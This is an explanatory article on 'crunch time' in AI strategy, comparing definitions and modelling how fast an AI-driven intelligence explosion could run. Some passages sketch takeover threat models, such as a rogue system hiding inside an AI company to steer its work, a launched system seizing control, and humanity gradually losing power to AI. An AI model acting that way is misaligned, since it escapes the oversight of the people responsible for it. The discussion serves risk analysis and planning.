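# Crunch time as a planning concept for the AI transition

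## What "crunch time" means and where the term comes from

In debates about how to handle the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence, crunch time is a short period in which the decisions that shape the outcome come unusually close together. The phrase ordinarily means the last stretch before a deadline. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe, adopted it because many of them expect a kind of deadline after which AI systems will be too capable for anyone to correct a mistake in how developers built them.

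A planner who expects crunch time has to decide how much work to do now and how much to leave until then. A researcher can work on a safety problem this year or wait until stronger AI systems exist to experiment on. A foundation can spend its money now or save it, and a government that can slow AI development only once has to choose when. These decisions depend on when crunch time comes, how long it lasts and what makes it special. The phrase helps little with these questions, because people have used it to mean anything from a few months to a century.

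### Takeoff, intelligence explosion and leverage

Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. In a gradual takeoff, each system is only somewhat better than the one before, but progress can still be fast. If a developer finished a slightly better system every week, after a year its newest system could be vastly better than its first.

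Expectations about the speed of the AI transition vary widely. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people who fear an AI catastrophe tend to expect AI to overturn society in five years, one year or even a week, and would like to stretch that to ten years. People who want AI to move faster tend to expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to cut that to 35. Someone who expects the transition to take 50 years has little reason to plan for a crunch time.

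An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Each better training method produces a model that is better at research and finds the next improvement sooner. Cotra thinks that progress people had expected to take 10, 20 or 30 years might then take a year or two, or even six months. She adds that software is only the first part of this loop. AI systems run on chips, which are made in factories using machines that other machines make, so AI would have to take over that whole chain before it could multiply without human labour. A gradual takeoff can still include an intelligence explosion, because no single step in the loop has to be large.

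Leverage is how much a unit of effort changes the outcome. It equals the importance of a decision multiplied by how much a given person can influence it. Suppose a treaty would raise the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points, and a year of one researcher's work would raise the chance of the treaty by 0.1 points. That year would add 0.01 points to the chance of a good outcome. Suppose also that a good choice of safety test at one company would add only 1 point, but the same researcher knows the people in charge and could raise the chance of that choice by 5 points in a year. That year would add 0.05 points, five times as much, though the decision is a tenth as important. No one has leverage over a past decision, however important it was. Because influence depends on the person, an official in Washington may have high leverage in a month when an engineer in San Francisco has only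 the usual amount.

### Yudkowsky: the present era

Later writers trace the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher then at the Singularity Institute and the founder of the forum LessWrong. In late 2009 the forum's members voted on questions for him. He filmed his answers on 11 December, and the forum published the videos in January 2010 as *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. A volunteer transcribed them in November 2011 as the *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*.

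Yudkowsky used the phrase in his answer to the fifth question. At a conference shortly before, the investor Peter Thiel had said he wished that everyone working on string theory would move to AI or ageing, and nobody present objected. The questioner asked whether Yudkowsky really thought an intelligent person had only two legitimate occupations, working on the coming of superintelligence or getting rich on Wall Street to pay for that work, and where that left Michelangelo, Beethoven and science fiction. Yudkowsky in essence said yes. "This is crunch time for the entire human species," he said, and he compared the situation to the hour before a final exam. He said the period might last a decade, 30 years or however long it turned out to be, and that it was crunch time "relative to the broad sweep of human history".

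The original meaning covers everyone alive and most of a working life. It can help people choose a cause, since Yudkowsky argued that, at the margin, civilisation needs more work on the dangers of AI and less new art, but it doesn't help them choose when to act within the era. The exam comparison is misleading here, because nobody can skip sleep for 30 years the way a student can for an hour. Yudkowsky's practical advice in the same answer suited the longer span. He thought a banker who earns $500,000 should probably keep $100,000 to live on rather than $50,000, because more people would donate if they could bear to live the same way. He also doubted that anyone could feel the urgency for more than an hour at a time.

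Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, still uses the term in its wide sense in his newsletter *Crunch Time for Humanity*, which covers the challenges facing the whole species. His reasons for using it have narrowed toward AI, though. He once thought the AI transition was probably decades away, but since early 2023 he has taken seriously the possibility that it is only years off.

### Tyre: the last stretch

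The narrower sense dates from March 2021, when Eli Tyre, another writer in the LessWrong circle, coined "final crunch time" for a last stretch of a few months to a few years. He distinguished it from plain "crunch time", which he defined as this century. Tyre kept hearing that most of the work on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend) will happen in the last few years before the deadline. He took that claim as given and asked what people in 2021 should do about it.

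Tyre thought the work would change during that period. Alignment research in 2021 was mostly abstract, partly because some researchers believed only deep theory could help and partly because nobody had powerful systems to experiment on. Near the end, researchers would have systems that resembled the ones that had to be safe and were capable enough to fail in roughly the ways that mattered. New AI research tools might also arrive every month or faster. Most of the post lists what to prepare beforehand, from fields to study to ways of resting. It is much less useful to a minister or a diplomat, because Tyre was writing about research and the few hundred people he imagined doing it under terrible strain.

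When other users nominated the post for a retrospective prize, Tyre wrote that he wished he had chosen other words. Despite his one-sentence explanation, readers had dropped "final" and so lost Yudkowsky's point that the crunch had already started. Tyre was inclined to rewrite the post around "the AI endgame", but that did not quite satisfy him either, since an endgame suggests a player making the last moves of a grand strategy, and he had in mind people frantically hacking together a passable solution. People have since used "crunch time" both for the final period and for the crunch already under way.

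### P₂B: when to stop preparing

Another definition doesn't depend on dates. Rose Hadshar, a researcher who surveyed the confusion over the term in January 2023, approvingly quoted a post that defines crunch time as the period in which aiming for direct effects becomes relatively more important than "P2B". The wording probably comes from a September 2022 post, "Replacement for PONR concept" (PONR stands for "point of no return"), which links to the essay that introduced the abbreviation "P2B".

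That essay, *P₂B*, appeared on LessWrong in 2021. Its title is a recursive acronym for "Plan to P₂B Better". *P₂B* argues that most good plans begin with steps toward better planning. A planner can improve its own planning, give itself better options, or bring in more planners who share its goal. On this account, survival, money and self-improvement are useful for nearly any purpose because each does one of those things. Even looking up from a phone while walking counts, since half a second later the walker plans with better information about where the door is. The essay calls this passing the buck, usually to one's future self, who should be closer to the goal.

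A planner who always deferred action would never reach the goal, so the essay's brief advice is to take an obvious action when it leads directly there. Until then, most of the effort may go into preparation. A commenter defending the essay argued that for almost any goal the best course is mostly P₂B, with occasional thought about the goal itself. On this definition, crunch time is when the balance shifts toward direct action. For example, a safety researcher who has spent years learning, recruiting and raising money turns to testing a model that a company is about to deploy.

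This definition is the most useful to an individual because it identifies which behaviour should change. But "relatively more important" is ambiguous. It could mean that direct action is now more important than preparation, or only that direct action matters more, compared with preparation, than it did last year. The second condition is far easier to meet. The definition also doesn't require the world to be at a turning point. For example, someone who will retire next spring has few chances left to put off direct action, whatever AI systems can do.

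### Hadshar: a bunching of decisions

Hadshar's account starts from all the decisions that affect how the transition to transformative AI turns out. Some matter more than others, some are easier to influence, and nobody knows how they are spread over time. She observed that people use "crunch time" for a period in which the important decisions that can still be influenced are particularly concentrated. There may or may not be such a period, and she sketched several other patterns, including a slow decline and a series of separate lumps.

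Many kinds of choices count as decisions here. A reader's list under Hadshar's post included OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the signal a developer trains a model on, the hardware it runs on, the laws a parliament passes, and advance plans for an AI system that misbehaves. Crunch time therefore concerns governance as much as research. Hadshar allowed that different fields might have their own crunch times, such as one for people working on AI policy in Washington and another for people pursuing a particular line of safety research.

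The definition is broad enough to cover both a single day and a period of five years. It also covers one actor making one choice, a case Hadshar thought so different from one with thousands of actors that using the same word for both might do harm. For planning, a crunch time is best understood as a period in which many choices carry unusual weight. A single decisive act, such as one company's launch of a system that then seizes control, could happen during such a period or without one occurring at all.

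Hadshar saw three uses for the concept when the bunching is real. It can show people when to switch from preparing to acting, compress a great deal of information about the world into one signal, and help many people coordinate. Her definition doesn't specify the cause or length of the bunching, so it can be used with almost any forecast about AI.

### Stein-Perlman and Cotra: tied to the technology

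Later in 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman, who was then studying ways to slow AI development, defined crunch time as the period shortly before developers deploy critical models, meaning models dangerous enough that failing to align them could be a disaster. He examined the common belief that time is more valuable in this period. In its favor, stronger models would help with safety research, everyone would know better what the critical models look like, and companies could spend the extra resources needed to make the dangerous system safe, because it would exist. Against it, more people would be competing for influence, and events might move too fast to follow. He concluded that the belief is roughly right, but that it depends on the goal and, to a large extent, on whether the people involved realise that critical models are close.

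Others made more productive research part of the definition. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer used crunch time for a period shortly before critical systems in which alignment research is much more productive, and judged that it had not begun. A reader replied that research might never become so much more productive, and that if the next generation of models could be critical, crunch time was effectively now. They disagreed about the definition rather than the evidence, since the reader thought being close to critical systems was enough and the writer also required the gain in productivity.

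Cotra's version of crunch time begins inside the AI companies, "when AI is rapidly accelerating AI R&D". She pictures systems that may not yet be very dangerous at the start but that, by default, might become an uncontrollable superintelligence about 12 months later. She gave the interview on 20 October 2025, and the podcast's host, Wiblin (2026), published it the following February as *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*. Wiblin's written summary gives the window as perhaps a year or less.

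Crunch time "isn't 100% a special thing", she said, and nobody should wait for it before starting to use AI on safety problems. It is a prediction about when work that was hard to automate becomes easier to automate. The prediction could fail in a way that makes her definition disagree with the Forum writer's. AI systems might become superb at AI research and remain poor at everything else. As she described it, people would then know that it was crunch time, with six months left and then three, but would have no AI help worth using.

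Only her definition has a starting point that people could in principle observe as it happened. Tyre and Stein-Perlman count backwards from a future event, so nobody can be sure the period has started until that event is close or past. Hadshar's definition requires a judgment about the decisions still to come.

### Is late 2026 crunch time?

One date is enough to show how far apart the definitions lie.

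| Definition | What decides the matter | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2010 | Whether humanity is still in the era before superintelligence | Yes |
| Tyre, 2021 | How soon the critical systems arrive | Yes if they come within a few years |
| By P₂B | Whether a given person gains more by acting or by preparing | Yes for some people, no for others |
| Hadshar, 2023 | Whether important, influenceable decisions bunch around the date | Depends partly on decisions after 2026 |
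| Stein-Perlman, 2023 | How soon developers deploy critical models | Yes if deployment is close |
| Cotra, 2025 | How much AI is speeding up AI research | No on her forecast of October 2025 |

Cotra's row needs the most care. Wiblin summarises her as expecting the automation of AI research in the early 2030s, which would put late 2026 several years too early, but that forecast will be a year old by then and may be out of date. Her remarks give a rough yardstick of a fivefold speed-up (ten years of expected progress in two years) to a tenfold one (ten years in one). A company would meet that standard if its research ran several times faster than people could manage alone, but not if AI only helped its staff get a little more done. Whether late 2026 counts as crunch time in her sense therefore depends on measuring the speed-up, and the companies hold most of the data.

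The answers in the other rows depend mostly on forecasts. Suppose two people agree on everything that has happened up to late 2026, but one expects the critical systems in 2028 and the other in 2036. Both are in crunch time in Yudkowsky's sense, but only the first is in Tyre's. The first might still answer no to Hadshar's question, because they think the most important choices, about who would build the systems and under what law, were made years earlier. The second might answer yes by P₂B's standard if a law were up for a vote that month and they saw no later chance to shape it.

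The narrow definitions would pick out the same months only if automated AI research led quickly to the critical systems and the decisions worth influencing fell between the two. People who save money or effort for crunch time are mostly betting that both conditions will hold, and a takeoff without sudden jumps might seem to make that less likely.

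## The case that a short decisive period will come even if AI progress is gradual

A gradual takeoff could still produce a crunch time if progress were fastest when it mattered most. People who expect a crunch time usually think this will happen, because they expect AI systems to take over AI research before becoming too powerful to control.

### A smooth curve that passes quickly

Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems become very useful for safety research, and that systems too powerful for anyone to control would follow three years later at today's pace of progress. In the window between the two, people could use strong AI to prepare for dangerous AI. Suppose also that AI systems do a growing share of the research, so that research speed doubles with each year's worth of progress.

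After *p* years' worth of progress, research runs 2^*p* times as fast as it does today, so a small amount of progress d*p* takes 2^(−*p*) d*p* years. Integrating from *p* = 0 to *p* = 3 gives (1 − 1/8) / ln 2 ≈ 1.26 years, or about 15 months. The first year's worth of progress takes almost nine months, the second a little over four, and the third about two. The next three years' worth take (1/8 − 1/64) / ln 2 years, or a little under two months.

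Progress never jumps in this scenario. If a company finished a new system after each month's worth of progress, every system would improve on the previous one by the same amount. The systems would come out about a month apart at the start of the window and about four days apart at the end. The company's engineers might never see a surprising result. But if a parliament took 15 months to pass a law on the first system, the law would apply to the last one. The formula gives infinite progress after 17 months, so it is unreliable far beyond the window.

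### Which feedback loops could run inside a year

Research could only speed up like this if better AI made it easier to produce better AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which that could happen, each with its own built-in delay.

In the software loop, AI systems improve training algorithms, training data and the techniques developers apply after training. The main delay is training a leading model, which takes about three months. The techniques applied afterward take much less time. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, so that the same factories make better chips. Factories can start on a new design within weeks, but they need many months to make enough of the new chips to matter. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips has doubled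 about every 12 months, which suggests that it takes roughly a year to make as many chips as already exist. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more factories and do all the preceding work, including mining the raw materials. A new chip factory takes years to build.

Davidson and his co-authors also estimated the chance that each loop would make progress keep accelerating once AI systems do all the work in it. They left aside human obstacles such as regulation and war.

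| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | About 50% | Not applicable |
| Chip technology | Many months | About 65% | About 75% |
| Chip production | Years | About 80% | About 90% |

The software loop is the quickest but the least likely to sustain itself, because software researchers have to keep finding ideas that get harder to find. The production loop needs little beyond raw materials, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. But a crunch time of a year or less would have to come almost entirely from software, because the chip technology loop might complete one cycle in that time and the production loop would not complete any.

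AI software has enough room to improve that physical limits won't constrain progress in the short run. Davidson and colleagues think better software alone could have the same effect as about 13 more tenfold increases in computing power before it reached those limits. If recent trends hold, that would produce about four leaps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

Cotra, who recommends their paper, is more optimistic than most about how soon AI could automate physical work. She told 80,000 Hours that within a year or two of beating the best human experts at any remote computer task, AI systems might control enough robots to do all the work of making more of themselves. But the robots would still have to build factories, and at today's construction speeds the first round would take longer than the window in the example above.

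Delays are also a problem for the software loop. In the example, the last year's worth of progress takes about two months, which is less than one training run. If developers kept to three-month runs, the model released as the window closed would use methods 15 months' worth of progress behind the latest ones. Either progress would slow to the pace of the training runs, or each new model would be a much larger step than the one before. In the second case, the takeoff would no longer be gradual. Developers could avoid this by repeatedly improving one model after training, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much either would help. Toby Ord discusses the theory of such delays in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

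### How long the window might last

Cotra allows that her default of about 12 months could be two years or six years. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports Davidson's central estimate, from March 2025, that three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and possibly as many as ten years of progress. If three years of progress separate useful systems from uncontrollable ones, his central estimate also gives a window of a year.

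*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) gives a more explicit calculation of how fast progress would go once AI systems did all AI research. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found modern AI, and senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic, among them Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark.

They first estimated the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day, and models produce about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person up to eight hours. That is equivalent to the daily work of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. By comparison, leading AI companies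 employ thousands of researchers.

A workforce that large would permanently speed up research only if it could outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and his co-authors express this balance as *r*, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Under full automation, better software also means proportionally more AI researchers, so each doubling of quality arrives sooner than the last if *r* is above 1, and progress slows if *r* is below 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9.

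At the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality makes research 31% faster, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months at today's pace. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The published central estimates roughly imply the invented example's assumption that, from full automation onward, research speed doubles with each year's worth of progress. A year at today's pace contains about 2.7 doublings, and 2.7 increases of 31% multiply research speed by about 2.06.

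Those estimates are weak, however. The 90% ranges for *r* in the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of them progress might well fade. The historical data also come from years in which computing power grew very fast. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips. If so, *r* would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which could make them too low. Chan and colleagues point out all of this themselves. Davidson is one of their co-authors, so there is less independent confirmation than one would expect from the number of papers.

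### From a brief period to a decisive one

Fifteen hectic months would be no better a time to act than any other fifteen if people had already settled the outcome or could repair their mistakes afterwards. Proponents therefore need further premises to show that a brief period would be a crunch time, and none of these follows from the period being short.

One argument is that people make choices in this period that they cannot undo. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It forecasts that AI that can do the work of human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. People would then face new weapons, the chance for a small group to seize power, claims on resources in space and the question of what rights digital minds should have, all in quick succession.

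The same paper describes a thought experiment in which the history of 1925 to 2025 runs ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. People don't think or act any faster in this scenario, so the effect is the same as if technology advanced at its usual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

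This is good evidence that decisions would be important and badly made, but weaker evidence that an outsider could improve them, and leverage requires both. Speed makes decisions more important but harder for nearly everybody to influence. If a president has 20 minutes to decide, his decision matters enormously, but someone who hopes to send him a report has almost no chance of reaching him in time.

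Another premise is that the critical systems, or close relatives of them, exist during the period, so that researchers can experiment on them. Gradual progress helps the argument here, because if each system is only a little better than the one before, a flaw found in this month's system will probably be in next month's too. But this advantage shrinks as progress speeds up. In the example, a three-month safety study that starts as the window opens ends with the best systems a little over three months' worth of progress ahead of the one it examined. For a three-month study that finishes as the window closes, the gap is 15 months' worth. Safety research would have to speed up too, and that depends on whether AI labour can do the research.

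The remaining premise is that few people make the decisions. Davidson and his co-authors think a software explosion would probably begin in the United States and would put power in the hands of whoever owns the chips and algorithms. If progress also needed better chips, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have a say. If it needed many more factories, countries with a strong industrial base and looser rules, such as China and the Gulf states, might matter more. A software explosion, the fastest kind, would therefore also have the fewest people in charge. An engineer or board member at a leading company, or an official whom they listen to, would have very high leverage, while a researcher in another country could have less than they have now.

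Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about AI strategy, bases his argument on where the danger is greatest rather than on how fast AI progresses. The safety tax is how much developers have to spend on safety to stay safe, and he thinks it peaks when systems reach mild to moderate superintelligence.

He expects it to be low for systems about as clever as people, because they have few ways to cause an irreversible catastrophe. A rogue system of that kind would struggle to build a power base or to secretly become a leading AI laboratory, which would take enormous computing power and something like a large organisation. It might hide inside an existing company and steer the company's work, but the company has all the hard power and would be looking for this.

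He expects the tax to fall again by the time strong superintelligence arrives. By then researchers, many of them AI systems, would have worked out much of the general theory, and they might know how to build minds that are safe by construction and need little supervision.

The middle period is worse because systems are already dangerous while safety research may be lagging. AI systems might reach superhuman speed at one kind of research well before another, and Cotton-Barratt thinks capabilities research is more likely to come first. Developers can measure a system's performance much more easily than its safety, and judging which directions are safe may also take a philosophical competence that ordinary AI research doesn't need. He adds that people would have less shared understanding of the danger at this stage than later, which makes it harder to agree to a high safety tax.

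Cotton-Barratt's argument explains why one stretch of the curve should matter more than those on either side, which the speed argument does not. Combining the two gives a worrying result. If mild to moderate superintelligence lay in the three years' worth of progress that follow the window in the example, the world would pass through the most dangerous stretch in about two months. Much of the useful work would then have to happen before the peak, so he favours laying political groundwork early to help companies and governments bear the tax when it is high.

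He isn't confident in this picture and offered it mainly to start a discussion. The fall in the tax after the peak seems the least secure part, because it depends on advanced systems becoming wise as well as clever. A reader replied that even a superintelligence that did what its developers intended would have only a 30% or 40% chance of being philosophically competent without special effort. If that reader is right, the danger would start to climb in the middle stretch and might never come down, so the period would still be urgent but would be the start of a long emergency.

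### If the loop does not close

The best-supported objection is that AI may not speed up AI research enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much speedup is needed for self-sustaining acceleration, which it defines as AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in the number of human researchers, the stock of chips or other outside inputs.

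Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power developers need to reach a given ability) with the growth of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The second is how much AI ability rises as algorithms improve. It is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The third, how much research effort rises with each extra index point, is almost unknown. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

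The economists then made a rough estimate of the real figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies could not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the required 15%, which would have meant a gain of about ninefold. Cunningham and his co-authors also think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the real figure even further below 15%.

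Other features of the calculation narrow the gap. An average over 16 points hides any rise towards the end, and the economists believe that the gain per point is rising. The threshold itself depends on a 2024 estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training improve threefold a year. The economists also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold for the whole development process. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the engineers' own figure is above that. If research effort has also grown faster than threefold, as the companies' heavy use of their own coding systems suggests, the threshold goes back up. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak today and is getting stronger, and the numbers don't support a firmer conclusion. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration was very loose and that they could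 not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Chan and his co-authors also judge that companies have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham's calculation for this, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast for the full automation of coding three to five years later, partly because it expected less help from AI in the meantime. Its November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". A forecast that moves years later and then back within 12 months is a poor basis for choosing a date, though the latest change is toward an earlier one.

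The loop might also start and then stall, perhaps because AI can make only the easier improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, and several prominent researchers have remarked that AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. Progress would also stall if AI improved only part of the work. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use half the computing power. If AI cuts one step's use to almost nothing, the total halves and then stops falling until somebody improves the other step. Experiments could be such a bottleneck, since they took about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, with the rest going to final training runs. Chan and his co-authors say the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if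 experiments have to grow in step with the largest models.

AI systems might also speed up only the work that they can check quickly, such as coding, mathematics and the tuning of algorithms. Benchmark scores would then rise much faster, while judgement, learning in unfamiliar settings and most practical skills improved at the old rate. This possibility weakens the case for a crunch time more than a stall does. A system that is very good at making training more efficient but ordinary at everything else might not be able to take control of anything, though it could still be dangerous in narrow fields such as hacking.

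If the feedback loop stalls, by contrast, the window stays mostly intact, because a short window doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration. If AI systems replaced human researchers and tripled the pace of progress, and the pace then never rose again, three years' worth of progress would still take only one year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates rapid progress from self-sustaining acceleration mathematically. It uses a number, similar to the reproduction number of a disease, that is above 1 when improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

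The example from the start of this section can be run again with different assumptions about research speed. The times below are in months.

| Research speed | First three years' worth of progress | Next three years' worth | First ten years' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at today's level | 36 | 36 | 120 |
| Triples once, then stays there | 12 | 12 | 40 |
| Doubles with every three years' worth | 26 | 13 | 47 |
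| Doubles with every year's worth, up to four times today's | 16 | 9 | 37 |
| Doubles with every year's worth, without limit | 15 | 2 | 17 |

A bottleneck that caps research at four times its present speed adds only one month to the window, but the three years' worth of progress after the window then takes more than four times as long. So the dispute over whether the loop closes is mostly about what happens after the window. The length of the window depends more on whether AI gives research a large early boost, and on how far apart useful and uncontrollable systems are. If ten years' worth of progress separated them, the window would last little more than a year only if the loop kept accelerating, whereas it would last more than three years if research tripled in speed once and then stayed at that speed.

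## The case that the important decisions are spread out over time

Even if AI progress speeds up sharply near the end, the decisions that settle the outcome might come mostly before or after that period, or be spread evenly over decades.

### Hadshar's model as a curve

In Hadshar's model, every decision that affects the AI transition has an importance and an ease of influence, which together determine its leverage. Adding up the leverage of all the decisions made in each month gives a curve over time, and a crunch time is a tall, narrow peak on that curve. Some future decisions probably add nothing to the curve because they are as impossible to influence as past ones, but identifying them is hard.

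Nobody knows the curve's shape. There could be a few decisions or thousands, and they could come early or late, close together or far apart. An AI takeover could also end the curve abruptly by leaving people with nothing to decide. Hadshar left predictability out of the model, except insofar as unforeseen decisions are hard to influence. She also doubted that people would learn the curve's shape while living through it.

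Leverage can change over time quite differently from importance. Suppose that decisions about AI become twice as important every year for five years, while an outside researcher's influence over them halves every year because companies become more secretive and events move faster. The fifth year's decisions are 16 times as important as the first year's, but the researcher has a sixteenth of the influence, so her leverage is the same in every year. If her influence fell any faster, her best year would be the first. The case for a crunch time therefore depends on importance rising faster than influence falls, and most of the evidence for it concerns importance.

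### If the peak has already passed

One of Hadshar's alternatives is that the most important decisions are already in the past. An example may be the decision to train leading AI models first on enormous amounts of human writing and only later on particular tasks. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, suggests that this method may be unusually safe, because the models acquire a deep understanding of human values that later training can draw on. It would be much harder to teach human goals to a system that had learned from scratch to win at *StarCraft*. If that difference decides whether alignment succeeds, engineers made the field's most important safety decision years ago, probably for reasons that had little to do with safety.

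*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) links the concentration of AI research in a handful of companies to US research spending and tax relief in the 1990s and 2000s, and to investors who did well in the dot-com era and later funded companies such as OpenAI. A government that wanted public laboratories to build the leading systems would probably have found that much easier 25 years ago than now.

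In both examples, an early choice narrowed the later ones. It is much harder to show that the later choices hardly matter, which would have to be true for the peak to have passed. Developers keep changing what they do after the first stage of training, and they could lose whatever safety that stage provides. Jedlička himself borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison, in which an invention opens a door and people still decide whether to walk through it.

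### A slow loss of influence

Leverage could also disappear gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a takeover, a plot among AI systems or even a sudden advance in AI.

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today largely because they need people. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so businesses mostly make what people want. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, money stops flowing to workers, and businesses have less reason to make things for them. Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The paper gives the example of states that live off oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state that lived off taxes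 on AI profits could be in the same position, and if it also had AI police, it would not have to worry about officers refusing an order.

Suppose a finance ministry buys an AI system to check tax returns, then another to draft the tax rules, and the courts buy one to interpret them. Each purchase saves money and improves the service, and a country that refuses falls behind its rivals. Few people would campaign against any single purchase. By the time citizens object to the whole arrangement, strikes have little effect because the state no longer needs their labour. Leverage on Hadshar's curve is highest at the start and never spikes.

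Obvious remedies can make things worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages but also gains economic power over its citizens, who now rely on it for their living while it no longer relies on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest measuring it, for example by tracking the AI share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

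These arguments rest on incentives and historical comparison, and nobody has yet measured a loss of human influence on this scale. They also depend on how well societies serve people now. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and his co-authors assume institutions are already aligned enough with people that people can correct mistakes. If institutions already ignore most people, people have less influence left to lose, and the best time to act may have been decades ago.

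Jedlička doubts that the decline would be smooth. He complains that in these scenarios every feedback makes the problem worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements, and fight over it. Expectations could matter as much as the technology, just as a rumour can break a sound bank by prompting its customers to withdraw their money. A country might therefore have its political crisis over AI years before AI systems could do what people feared, and the decisions would cluster around that crisis.

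A process without jumps can also be quick. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who gave a 50% additional chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040. In Kulveit and colleagues' own illustration of automation, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. If the decline took less than ten years and did most of its damage in two or three, it would differ from a crunch time mostly in its cause. The decisions might then be concentrated just before the collapse, when rising pay gave people little reason to worry.

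*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines the two pictures in another way, describing gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. That event would be dramatic but a poor time to act, because people would already have lost much of their power to respond.

The slow danger could also follow the fast one. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the newsletter writer thezvi regards gradual disempowerment as a major problem even in worlds that survive the faster threats. A company could get through a frantic year and build superintelligence that does what its users ask, and people could then hand over the economy to it through many purchases that each seemed sensible. Planners who had used all their resources in the frantic year would have none left for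 the decades after it.

### Several peaks on different calendars

Hadshar's third alternative is a lumpy curve with many separate periods of important decisions. Some of those periods might have little to do with how powerful AI has become. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Remmelt (2025) warns that people who want to restrict AI are unprepared for a collapse in investment. In 2024 he argued that the aftermath of a crash would be an unusually good time to pass restrictions, because AI companies would lose money and political influence while the media turned against them. Artists, environmentalists and exploited workers could then form a coalition, despite their different complaints, to support limits on computing power or stronger product liability.

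No crash had come by October 2026, and Remmelt had become less sure that one was likely. A reader objected that his 2025 post did not say how anyone would make use of a crash. Remmelt also conceded that after a crash the public would doubt that human-level AI was possible, so laws aimed specifically at its dangers would be harder to pass. His proposal is still a good example of a lump in the curve, because a law that limits computing power would constrain developers even if lawmakers had passed it for another reason.

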